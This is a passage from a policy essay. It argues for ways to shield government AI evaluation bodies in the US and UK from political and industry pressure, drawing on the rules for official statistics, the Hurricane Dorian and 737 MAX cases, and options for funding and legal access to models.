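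Suppose the registered plan for an AI evaluation named success within ten attempts as the main measure, and the result was 72%, but a manager led the report with the single-attempt figure of 12%. An evaluator could attach a signed dissent, perhaps half a page long, giving the planned figure, and the manager would have to reply in the same document. A minister might still quote the 12%, but any reader could find the objection.

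The right to publish an objection needs a statute in the US, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The statute should forbid retaliation, set a deadline for the manager's reply, and allow dangerous technical details, but not the objection itself, to be removed. Some evaluators will use the right to press a favourite theory, but readers can judge between the two sides if the reply is published beside the objection.

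If a superior cancels a report, the evaluator's dissent has no report to accompany, so it should go to the legislature with the body's list of withheld tests. Taking the matter to anyone else would be whistleblowing, which needs its own legal protections.

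## Securing the right to publish

A signed dissent helps readers only if the report containing it is published. At both the US centre and the UK institute, political superiors can influence whether and when a report appears. This power would be harder to abuse if every release followed dates and rules set before anyone knew the result. Statistics offices have long used such routines, because any government would like to see bad unemployment figures early and delay their publication.

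### The British rules for official statistics

Ministers in Britain may see many official statistics before the public does, but the law limits what they can do with them. Under *The Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008*, they normally receive the final figures no more than 24 hours before publication. The department's chief statistician usually decides who gets them and must keep the number to a minimum. Recipients may prepare a statement, but may not pass on the figures or hint at whether they went up or down. They may point out a numerical or typing error, but may not otherwise use their access to change the content, presentation or timing of the release. The statistician publishes the job titles of everyone who had access. Anyone who gets the figures more than 24 hours ahead needs an exceptional reason, which the statistician must also publish.

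Under the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics*, the chief statistician approves the methods, content and timing of a release. Statisticians announce a specific date four weeks ahead where possible and explain any change to it. They also keep ministers' statements out of the release. This rule would have kept Howard Lutnick's remarks out of the US centre's announcement about DeepSeek. The science department, DSIT, which housed the UK institute until July 2026, had a similar policy for its own statistics, but the policy did not cover the institute's reports because AI evaluations are not official statistics.

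The UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics* (2010) describes weaknesses in the rules. A day before publication, hardly anyone can change a figure, but an adviser can still question the order of the tables, the balance of good and bad news, the year chosen for comparison, or whether a rising line is a trend or a fluctuation. A department can also avoid the time limit by giving a policy official a role in "quality assurance", which gives that official access at any stage. The authority recommended limiting early access to three hours, followed by about an hour after publication in which only the statisticians' explanation would be public.

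The Office for National Statistics (ONS) went further and ended early access to its statistics from 1 July 2017. In March it had cut both the number of people with access and the time they had, but by June its head had concluded that this was not working. In *Ending Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics Produced by ONS*, Pullinger (2017) wrote that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefits. Business Recorder noted that the decision followed reports of unusual trading in the pound before releases, often in the right direction, though the ONS denied a connection. The ONS still allows exceptions, which it lists on its website. There were eight in 2025, three of them for the Bank of England.

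Other departments still give early access to their figures. One *Pre-release access list* (2026) includes a political adviser to the prime minister, a communications adviser and press officers. In August, the Royal Statistical Society (2026) complained to a senior minister that figures therefore reach the public with a press line already attached, which makes people suspect spin. It also asked what had happened to an internal review that the previous ministers had promised.

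### A timetable for an AI finding

AI evaluation differs from statistics mainly in its urgency. A minister can safely wait to learn the inflation rate until it is published, but the security services may need to know today that a model can help someone build a weapon. An AI evaluation body therefore needs a separate channel for warning named officials as soon as evaluators are confident of a dangerous result. Evaluators would log each warning, and the officials who received it would have no say over the report.

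With that channel in place, ministers need only three hours with the finished report, rather than a whole day. That gives them enough time to prepare an answer but little time to argue about the wording. A release could then run as follows.

| Date | What the body does | What the minister may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Registers the test plan and fixes the publication date | Nothing, since any direction came earlier |
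| 19 March | Finishes testing and tells the company about flaws | Act on an urgent warning, if there is one |
| 20 April | Sends the draft to outside reviewers and the company | Nothing |
| 4 May | The head signs the final text | Nothing |
| 18 May, 6.30 am | Sends the text to the minister and a few named officials | Report factual errors in writing |
| 18 May, 9.30 am | Publishes the report, the list of recipients and any corrections | Respond an hour later, in a separate statement |

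The report appears 60 days after testing ends, whether the result is good or bad. The company gets time to fix a flaw without having to request a delay, and no official can schedule an awkward result for a day when few people will notice it. A uniform delay also keeps the timing from revealing the result. If reassuring reports took two weeks and alarming ones took ten, an attacker could identify the vulnerable models in week three by looking for missing reports.

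Only the body's head could postpone the publication date, and only for a reason on a published list, such as an error in the data or a flaw that the company has not yet fixed. The head would publish a notice stating who asked for the delay, the reason and the new date. A minister would need a formal order to override the date, as under Canada's statistics law. If the model is still secret on 1 March, the body can lodge the date with an outside custodian instead of announcing it.

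People may use a dangerous model throughout the sixty days, so the head should be free to publish early when users can protect themselves, for instance by switching off a feature.

### Edited drafts and forbidden interviews

The case for a ban on editing rests partly on what happened to American climate reports under President George W. Bush. Philip Cooney, a lawyer who had lobbied for the American Petroleum Institute, became chief of staff of the White House's environmental council in 2001. He edited drafts that government scientists and their supervisors had already approved. One draft said that the Earth "is undergoing" relatively rapid change, and he replaced those words with "may be undergoing". A House committee reported in 2007 that, in a single strategic plan, Cooney and colleagues had made at least 294 edits that exaggerated uncertainty or played down the human role in warming.

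Cooney told Congress that he had relied on a report by the National Academy of Sciences. Any one of his edits might pass as ordinary caution, and only someone with the successive drafts could see the pattern. Rick Piltz, who had resigned from the government's climate research programme, supplied them, and The New York Times published the story in June 2005. Cooney resigned within days and went to work for ExxonMobil. A published edit log would have let people see the pattern without anyone having to leave a job to expose it.

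Reshaping a report can also end up suppressing its findings. In 2003 the White House rewrote the climate section of an Environmental Protection Agency report so heavily that agency staff thought it no longer represented the science, and the agency dropped the section.

Canada's restrictions, by contrast, mostly affected what scientists could say about their research after publishing it. From 2007 the government of Stephen Harper required many federal scientists to get approval before speaking to journalists. In 2011 Kristi Miller, a government geneticist, published a study of dying salmon in the journal *Science*, but the office that serves the prime minister stopped her from giving interviews about it.

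In 2013 a union of government scientists invited 15,398 of them to take a survey, and 4,069 (26%) replied. Of those, 90% felt they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 24% said someone had directly asked them to exclude or alter information in a government document for non-scientific reasons. That 24% is about 980 people, or 6% of everyone invited, even if no one who didn't reply had received such a request. The union was in dispute with the government, but a direct request to alter a document is a fairly concrete thing to report.

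A new government lifted the restrictions in late 2015, and the scientists' contracts later included a right to speak about their research. In a 2017 survey, 53% of respondents still felt unable to speak freely. An act for an AI body should therefore let the evaluators who sign a report answer questions about it from the day it appears. If they can't, the minister's press office will explain details such as how a 50-million-token cap affects a result, which few journalists can work out on their own.

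### What an integrity policy achieved after Hurricane Dorian

On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the US coast, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. The National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted a correction about twenty minutes later, according to Gustafson (2019), *Request for Information Pursuant to the Inspector General Act of 1978*. The office could do this because the Department of Commerce's rules for clearing public statements, *Public Communications* (2008), let Weather Service staff give the public routine weather information without approval.

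Five days later the Weather Service's parent agency, NOAA, issued an unsigned statement that criticised the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms". Earlier forecasts had given parts of Alabama a small chance of strong winds, and the statement used this minor point to make a correct warning look wrong, which is an example of reshaping. *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts*, by the Commerce Department's inspector general (Gustafson, 2020), found that the statement followed a request from the acting White House chief of staff to the Commerce Secretary's office. CNN (2020) reported that Gustafson concluded the rebuke could have a "chilling effect" on forecasters' future safety messages. Agency officials disputed the findings, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report details political pressure in Sharpiegate*.

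NOAA also had a scientific-integrity policy with a complaints procedure. Its head of research, Craig McLean, publicly objected to the statement, and The Washington Times (2019) reported that the agency would investigate. NOAA gave the case to a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit outside the government. In June 2020 the panel vindicated the forecasters, finding that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its former communications director, Julie Roberts, had violated the policy. Nothing comparable exists for the US centre's troubles in 2026.

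But the ruling came nine months after the storm. The policy covered only people at NOAA, so the panel could not rule against anyone in the White House or the Commerce Secretary's office. NOAA did not discipline Jacobs, and the Senate confirmed him as its permanent head in October 2025. McLean lost his additional post as acting chief scientist in 2020, after asking new political appointees to acknowledge the integrity policy. In July 2025 NOAA put on leave two officials who had worked on the Dorian case, although it gave unrelated reasons.

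Even the inspector general had trouble publishing. On 1 July 2020 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2020) complained to the Secretary about the handling of its finished report. Government Executive's *IG* (2020) quotes the office's claim that the department had "delayed, thwarted and effectively estopped" publication. The department denied this. The full report came out eight days after the complaint.

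The forecasters' exemption from clearance helped people in Alabama more than the integrity policy did, because it let the forecasters give them a correct forecast within twenty minutes. A right to publish without permission lets staff inform the public immediately, while an integrity policy, though still worth having, mainly establishes afterwards who broke the rules.

### Who judges a complaint

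Before 2025, career officials generally handled complaints under American integrity policies. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), which covered the US centre, banned suppressing or altering findings for political purposes. It also banned censorship and "unreasonable delay" during clearance.

President Trump changed this on 23 May 2025 with the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which returned agencies to the integrity policies of January 2021 until they wrote new ones. It also put a "senior appointee", usually a political one, in charge of judging alleged violations. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline. Unless a law requires otherwise, this process is the "sole and exclusive" way to handle complaints, so an outside panel like the one in the Dorian case could probably rule only if the appointee invited it to.

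The administration argues that scientists and agencies had themselves misused science. The order gives three main examples: health officials let a teachers' union edit guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic, the fisheries service relied on a worst-case projection for right whales that the service itself thought was "very likely" wrong, and agencies used an extreme climate scenario based on implausible amounts of coal. Many of the order's principles, such as reproducibility and openness about uncertainty, are uncontroversial. The order also directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings, which would help anyone checking an AI evaluation.

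Critics mostly object to how the order is enforced. *Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor, 2025) quotes professors David Michaels and Wendy Wagner, who argue that the order lets political appointees "override conclusions and interpretations of government scientists". The Office of Representative Tonko's *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science* objects to appointees' power to "correct" scientific work. *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* (Gehrke and Pacenza, 2026) argues that agencies have since used the order to justify removing information from public view.

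Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, replied that elected governments need protection from "the excessive influence of the scientific establishment" and that the people's representatives should help direct publicly funded research. Taylor notes that Kratsios did not directly answer the criticism of the enforcement process. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, thought it logical to worry that the order would be misused, but also blamed scientists for being slow and defensive when critics found real errors.

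Kratsios's argument supports letting politicians choose what to study. It is a much weaker argument for letting them judge complaints, because a complaint about political interference usually accuses a politician's appointee. The order's own examples support the same distinction. If the union's edits were improper, the remedy is to stop outsiders on either side from editing findings. A court, not a political appointee, overturned the whale decision.

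The effect on the US centre became clearer in 2026, when *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, a review for the Union of Concerned Scientists, found that NIST had gone back to an older policy that was vague about who enforced it and did not explain how to resolve a complaint (Barbati-Dajches, 2026). In August the Department of Commerce issued *Scientific Integrity* (2026), new rules for any of its units that lack a procedure. An officer designated by the Secretary decides whether to investigate, picks the five investigators and makes the final ruling. The time limits for the stages add up to 171 days, so a complaint about an AI report could still be unresolved when the model is no longer among the most advanced.

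The new rules improve on the Dorian case in one respect, which is that complaints about staff who work directly for the Secretary or Deputy Secretary go to the inspector general. But the head of the agency decides how far the order's requirements apply to national-security work. Tests for hacking and biological weapons probably count as such work, so the Secretary could decide that the order does not protect them.

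### Findings that would help an attacker

Some evaluation results are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, for instance, could help someone make one. An official who stops such a report may be acting responsibly. But a complete ban on publishing, such as the one reported at the US centre in 2026, also hides the fact that a model is dangerous.

The body can avoid this by splitting every report into a public finding and a restricted annex. The finding gives the model and version, the risk, the planned measure, the result with its uncertainty, and the alarm threshold. In the earlier example, it might read: "With safeguards off, the model completed the task in 72 of 100 sets of ten attempts (95% interval about 63% to 80%). The alarm threshold is 20%." The annex contains the prompts, tools and transcripts, and describes the flaw that made the attack work.

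A panel of three could decide what goes in the annex, and the minister should not. The panel would have a retired judge as chair, an evaluator from another team and a security specialist. The minister and the company could send it written arguments. It would move a passage to the annex only if the passage would save a capable attacker substantial work. If removing the passage would also change a careful reader's view of how dangerous the model is, the panel would have to replace it with a safe summary. The panel would state in the public part how many passages it had removed and why.

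An American advisory board tried something similar with bird flu in December 2011. It asked two journals to publish the conclusions of two studies without the methods, because the researchers had made the virus spread between ferrets. But the government had no working system for giving the methods to scientists who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in full. An AI body should therefore decide in advance who may read its annexes. The list would include the developer, the security services and evaluators in allied countries.

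Publishing even the short finding is sometimes dangerous. If anyone can download a model, attackers who read that it gives useful help with a pathogen will know which one to get, and the developer cannot fix the copies already in circulation. The panel should then be able to withhold the whole finding for, say, 90 days at a time. The body would still count the report in its six-monthly list to the legislature, so that legislators could see if the number of secret findings was growing.

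Every full report, including the annex, should go to a legislative committee whose members can handle secrets. The committee also needs some power to publish. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent a report on the threat from Russia to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, for clearance in October 2019. Johnson did not clear it until after the December election, and it appeared only in July 2020. A committee for AI should be able to announce that it disagrees with a redaction and, after hearing from the security services, release its own summary. Politicians sometimes leak secrets, so members might read the annexes in a secure room. The senior opposition member should have the same access as the chair, because the governing party will usually have a majority on the committee.

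### When the company can refuse

If an evaluation body needs a company's consent to publish, the company can block a finding without a minister's help. In medicine, for example, Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed in the late 1980s to compare Synthroid, a leading thyroid drug, with cheaper versions. The manufacturer paid for the study under a contract that required its written consent for publication. Dong found the drugs equivalent, and her team estimated that switching could save American patients $356 million a year. She withdrew the paper in January 1995, shortly before a medical journal was due to print it, because the company had threatened legal action. The paper appeared in 1997.

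The Commerce Department's clearance rules create a similar problem for the US centre. They protect research papers quite well. Managers may not refuse a paper because of its policy implications, and an author can appeal and should get a written ruling within two business days. But a paper that contains proprietary information loses this protection. A report on an unreleased model can hardly avoid such information, so it would probably count as an official communication. If it is controversial, a public affairs office should also approve it. Press officers may not alter the science, but they can refuse approval, and the final appeal is to the Deputy Secretary, a political appointee.

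The developer-consent clause in H.R. 9363 could give companies a legal power to block publication. A minister could then easily suppress a result by telling the company that the government would understand if it objected. The company would cite its trade secrets, and the evaluators would withhold the result to comply with the law. An order to the evaluators could leave a record, but with this approach an investigator would find no improper instruction in the body's files.

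Companies have legitimate secrets, such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training methods. An agreement can list these before testing starts and state that scores, success rates and descriptions of failures are not among them. The company would get ten working days to mark passages in the draft for removal, and the redaction panel would decide which ones to cut. If the company missed the deadline, the body would publish the draft.

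### What the UK institute publishes

The UK institute already does part of this voluntarily. Its Zero Energy report named the models and gave their results and the test conditions, but did not explain how to repeat the attack. The institute also reported its own failed containment in August. The US centre had stopped publishing reports on particular systems.

The institute still chooses what to release, and no law limits how early ministers see a report or what changes they can request. The public also has no full list of its tests, so readers cannot tell whether Zero Energy was one of three evaluations that autumn or one of thirty. This matters most for tests of safeguards, where the institute normally shares its results with the company first. In the Lords exchange about two Anthropic models, for example, the minister confirmed only that the institute had tested them.

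The institute could fix much of this without legislation. It could adopt the statisticians' access rules now, log every minister and adviser who sees a draft, and report twice a year how many tests it has finished and how many reports it has withheld.

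## Securing money and access to models

Even if an evaluation body has the right to publish, a minister can silence it by leaving it without the money or models it needs to run tests. This can be hard to recognize as interference because it requires no improper instruction, governments often cut budgets, companies have their own reasons for delay, and the body can still report honestly on whatever it manages to test.

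A small cut to the computing budget can do a lot of damage to an evaluation. A run with the UK institute's cap of 50 million tokens costs about $10, so testing one model on 200 hacking tasks, ten times each, would cost about $20,000. If costs fall in proportion to the cap, the same tests would cost $1,000 with the institute's lower cap of 2.5 million. An official could save $19,000 by trimming the computing budget and leaving the evaluators to decide what to give up. With one recent model, the lower cap reduced the measured time horizon to a sixth of what it was with the higher cap.

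### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because most of the experts who advised it on technology worked for the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set the office's policies. The board chose the director for a term of up to six years and could dismiss the director early. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports and papers. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reported that by 1995 it had a budget of about $22 million and 190 employees. Adjusted for inflation, that budget is more than three times what the US centre gets now.

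Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995, and congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget. Closing the OTA would provide about 11% of that. Critics said the office duplicated other agencies' work and was too slow, since a report could take 18 months or more. Some Republicans also thought it was biased. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had accused OTA staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's planned missile shield, although three reviewers chosen by the office's director defended the OTA study in question.

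It is hard to tell how much such resentment mattered. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that proposed the cut, said the office had "done a good job" and that other agencies could take over its work. Congressional Quarterly, which AIP cited, gave the simpler explanation that the office had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill".

The House voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million. In the Senate, an attempt to save the office failed 54 to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The committee that reconciled the two chambers' bills then ended the office altogether.

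Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the OTA still exists in law, with all its duties and powers but no money, staff or board. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out.

Repealing an act takes the same votes as cutting off an agency's money, but if Congress does nothing, the act stays in force while the money normally runs out. A statutory duty to test models would therefore give an evaluation body little protection unless its funding also continued by default. The founding act could provide that last year's budget, adjusted for inflation, continues until the legislature votes for a different figure. It could also require a separate vote for any cut above 10%, so that members would have to decide openly on the evaluators' funding instead of approving a long spending bill that omitted it.

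Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) despite its bipartisan board, and some critics said the office mainly served the board's members. An AI evaluation body whose reports hospitals, banks and local governments use every month would have more people to defend it.

### What the evaluation bodies have to spend

The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That was about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST, a total cited in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the centre's annual funding to about $15 million.

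DSIT (2025) allotted the UK institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30 in its October 2025 spending plans. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If the government spread the additional money over three years, for example, the institute would have £100 million a year during that period.

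AP put CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the UK institute's, which fits $10 million against £60 million (about $80 million). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the UK institute's budget at almost six times CAISI's, which fits £66 million (about $89 million) against $15 million, including the loan. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the loan is temporary.

| American proposal | Amount a year | What it is |
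|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Authorisation for 2027–2032 |
| IFP's "limited" centre | $26 million | Estimate of the minimum useful budget |
| President's budget request | $27 million | Request for fiscal 2027 |
| IFP's "equipped" centre | $84 million | Estimate for all the tasks in the AI Action Plan |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Authorisation for 2027–2029, in a draft bill |

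An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money, and a separate appropriation has to provide it. Transformer attributes the $20 million in H.R. 9363 to a ceiling imposed by the House Appropriations Committee. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft that also includes that figure. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". So the small budget alone is not evidence that the White House wants the centre to fail.

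Most of the money goes on people. IFP puts the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 of them, with almost nothing left for computing, contractors or support staff. Transformer reports that the UK institute has over three times as many staff as the US centre. It also notes that OpenAI, in its published safety documents for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic, in those for Mythos and Fable, credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. The US centre may have reported flaws privately, but one would expect such a gap given the budgets.

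### Who gains leverage from each source of money

| Source | Who gains leverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Legislators who write spending bills, and managers who divide the money | A bad year can close the body |
| Multi-year settlement | The finance ministry, mostly at renewal | Ministers can often reopen it |
| Industry levy | Companies, if they can avoid or renegotiate it | The body may come to depend on a few payers |
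| Endowment | Trustees and whoever appoints them | Expensive to set up and slow to grow |

If a body depends on annual appropriations, politicians embarrassed by a finding it publishes in March may decide its budget that autumn. Late appropriations can also hurt it. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, but AIP reported that Congress still had a funding deadline of 11 December to meet. Until an agency's appropriation passes, stopgap laws usually hold its spending at the old level and stop it from starting new programmes.

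Managers inside the executive also have leverage. Roll Call and IFP both report that Congress gave the US centre "up to" $10 million, which sets no minimum. IFP points out that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion research account and could move some of that money to the centre. IFP recommends this as a quick remedy, and it would be one, but a centre that depends on transfers from its superiors can lose them without a vote in Congress.

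A **multi-year settlement** makes it slower for a government to punish an evaluation body by cutting its funding. The British plan let the institute hire people in 2026 with some confidence of paying them in 2029. But DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the right to reallocate money, and nine months later the prime minister broke up the department. The plan also kept the institute's annual budget at £60 million for four years. With inflation of 3%, that sum would buy about 8% less in the last year than in the first. The additional £120 million more than makes up for this loss, but the chancellor could decline to add any money at the next Budget.

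An **industry levy** spares taxpayers the cost and can free the body from the finance ministry. How safe it is depends on whether companies can avoid paying it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks, and a bank could change regulator by changing its charter. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue from 2003 until September 2008, when it collapsed in the largest bank failure in American history. An AI levy would have even fewer payers. If five companies funded the body equally, losing one would cut its budget by a fifth.

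The levy should therefore be compulsory, set by a formula in the act and paid to the tax authority, so that the evaluators never negotiate with the companies about it. Another difficulty for a country such as the UK is that most of the companies paying would be American. The US has threatened tariffs over other countries' taxes on digital services, and it might respond to an AI levy in the same way.

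Voluntary contributions are worse than a levy because the donor can stop them. The EPIC Act, a bill, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including the centre's. IFP recommends using the foundation for fellowships and partnerships, but not for the centre's core work. That limit is important because a company that pays for half the fellows at an evaluation body has influence over it, even if it never mentions the funding.

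An **endowment** is the hardest kind of funding to cut. But if the trustees spend 4% a year, an annual budget of $100 million requires $2.5 billion at the start, and a government that provides that much will probably want to choose the trustees.

No source of funding protects a body whose own head refuses the money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded through the Federal Reserve, so Congress does not vote on its budget each year. In February 2025 its acting head, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. In July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

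The best way to fund an AI evaluation body is probably a compulsory levy. The legislature would set a five-year total, and the body would receive an instalment automatically each quarter, whether or not its head asked for it. A country that can't impose a levy could pay the same total from general taxation. Either way, the act should guarantee enough computing power for the tests it requires. The UK institute's priority access to computing is valuable, but someone else can change the order of priority.

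### Access that depends on goodwill

Under a voluntary agreement, a company that dislikes its results can stop supplying models, or supply them later and with less technical help.

The White House's reported request in September 2026, which deprived the UK institute of 17 days of access, came with two justifications. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the first, that American agencies should go first "because they're American companies". A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), gave a fuller one: the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. This is a serious reason, since a model that is very good at hacking could expose flaws in government networks, but it does not explain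 why a close ally's testers, who might find those flaws first, had to wait.

The request was part of a wider change. Two months earlier, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute also had other trouble with access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

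On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with the developers and the US government. Access therefore seems to have been restored at least partly through diplomacy, which is ministers' work. An institute that relies on ministers to restore its access has another reason to avoid displeasing them.

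A company can also complain to a minister while continuing to supply models. It might tell the minister's office that the evaluators are holding up a launch, or that their draft could affect a decision about where to build a data centre. The minister's adviser then asks the institute to be pragmatic. This puts the institute under pressure even though the company has kept its side of the agreement and nobody has given an order.

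Ministers have good reasons to listen to AI companies. The Treasury's package of October 2026 included £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic would support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, and there is no sign that either company asked for anything in return. But the government now relies on the two companies for a flagship project while its evaluators test their models.

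To reduce these risks, an evaluation body without legal powers could offer every company the same published terms, covering how many days of access it needs, which version of the model, and whether the safeguards are off. Companies would give six months' notice before leaving. Ministers' offices would log every contact with a company about an evaluation and send the log to the body's head. The body would also list each major model it had no chance to test before release, with the company's reason. This list works better when most companies cooperate, because exceptions then stand out.

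The body should also be ready to test a model on the day of its release, as an ordinary paying customer. This gives weaker evidence because the safeguards will be on. The company could also close the account, but a short law protecting public evaluators from this would be much easier to pass than one giving them the power to demand unreleased models.

### Access backed by law

Since August 2026 the EU has been able to require companies to give it access to their AI models, while the UK has to request it. Under the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, or if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It can require access through the company's normal interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up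 to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company facing that penalty can't withdraw when it dislikes a result, but it can still go to court or do only what the law requires. Voluntary partners often lend engineers and switch off safeguards within days, and that willingness is much harder to compel than access. The power is also weaker before release, when the UK institute does some of its most useful work, because the act generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market.

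A legal power to compel access to models moves leverage from the company to whoever decides when to use that power. In the EU, the Commission makes that decision, and it has a competing interest in trade. An automatic trigger for testing would help here as well, because a commissioner who wanted to prevent an evaluation would have to stop it rather than simply not start it.

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, backed a third arrangement. He told MPs that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risks (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Embedded evaluators would see far more than visitors who get a model for ten days, but they would also work every day among the people they were judging. In the same exchange, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an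 evaluator had published about the company's use of AI in safety work. Any agreement to embed evaluators should therefore settle what they may publish before they start work.

### Offshore oil and the 737 MAX

The US Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected their royalties and enforced the safety rules. Leases and royalties brought in billions of dollars a year, so more drilling made the agency look more successful. It had about 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico and could not match the companies' pay. It also took many of its technical standards from the industry's trade association. The department's inspector general found that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting and fishing trips from companies. One had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it.

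On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. The rules of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, did not require that test or explain how to interpret it. The gifts its staff had accepted from oil companies attracted more attention, but the agency's lack of expertise and its interest in revenue probably mattered more. The government then split the agency into three, with separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

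The problem at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was its practice of delegating much of the work of certifying aircraft designs to the manufacturers' own employees. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work. On the 737 MAX, the FAA first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had meanwhile given more power to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees with delegated duties perceived undue pressure. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

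The FAA had good reasons each time it delegated work to Boeing. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, the FAA was short of staff, and Congress had encouraged it to delegate more. But the FAA gradually lost the knowledge it needed to tell which work it should have kept. An AI evaluation body could lose its expertise in the same way. If it lets a company run the routine tests because the company's engineers are faster, two years later nobody on its own staff may be able to say whether the company chose good prompts. To prevent this, the body should repeat a random sample of any tests it delegates, perhaps one in five, and never delegate the choice of which tests matter.

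The comparison with AI fails in some respects:

- **The power to say no.** Both American agencies could stop a project, so companies had much to gain from capturing them. The US centre and the UK institute can't stop a release. A company gains less from influencing them, although a favourable quotation from a government tester is still worth having.
- **Revenue.** Neither body collects money from AI companies as the Minerals Management Service did from oil companies. The nearest equivalent is the wish of the governments above them for growth and investment.
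- **Settled standards.** Aviation had decades of agreed tests, so investigators could compare what the FAA did with what it should have done. AI evaluators are still inventing theirs, and a gentle test is harder to recognise.
- **Visible failure.** Two crashes within five months exposed the flaw in the MAX. If an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, criminals may use it for a long time before anyone connects the harm to a particular model.

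The last two differences make capture harder to detect in AI than in either of these industries.

The oil case is also relevant to a proposal for the UK institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to rely less on access before release and to help build a British industry of private AI assurance, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They are right that the institute needs work that no company can stop, and its free testing software, Inspect, which other countries' evaluators already use, is a good example. But a growth target would give the institute a reason to favour results that help the industry, so another public body should be responsible for promoting it.

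### People who have worked for both sides

An AI evaluation body can hardly avoid hiring from the companies it tests, because few other people have worked on frontier models. According to the AI Security Institute, Jade Leung previously led a team at OpenAI, two of its research leaders have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. Paul Christiano, the US centre's head of AI safety, led work on alignment at OpenAI. Kratsios wants the US centre to recruit people for "tours of duty", so they will leave again, often for the same companies.

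Staff hired from AI companies bring knowledge that the Minerals Management Service badly lacked. They may also own shares in those companies, have friends there or hope for a future job there. American rules generally keep new federal employees out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency grants an exception. Employees who leave can never represent their new employer to the government on a specific matter they handled in office, but they can usually advise it behind the scenes.

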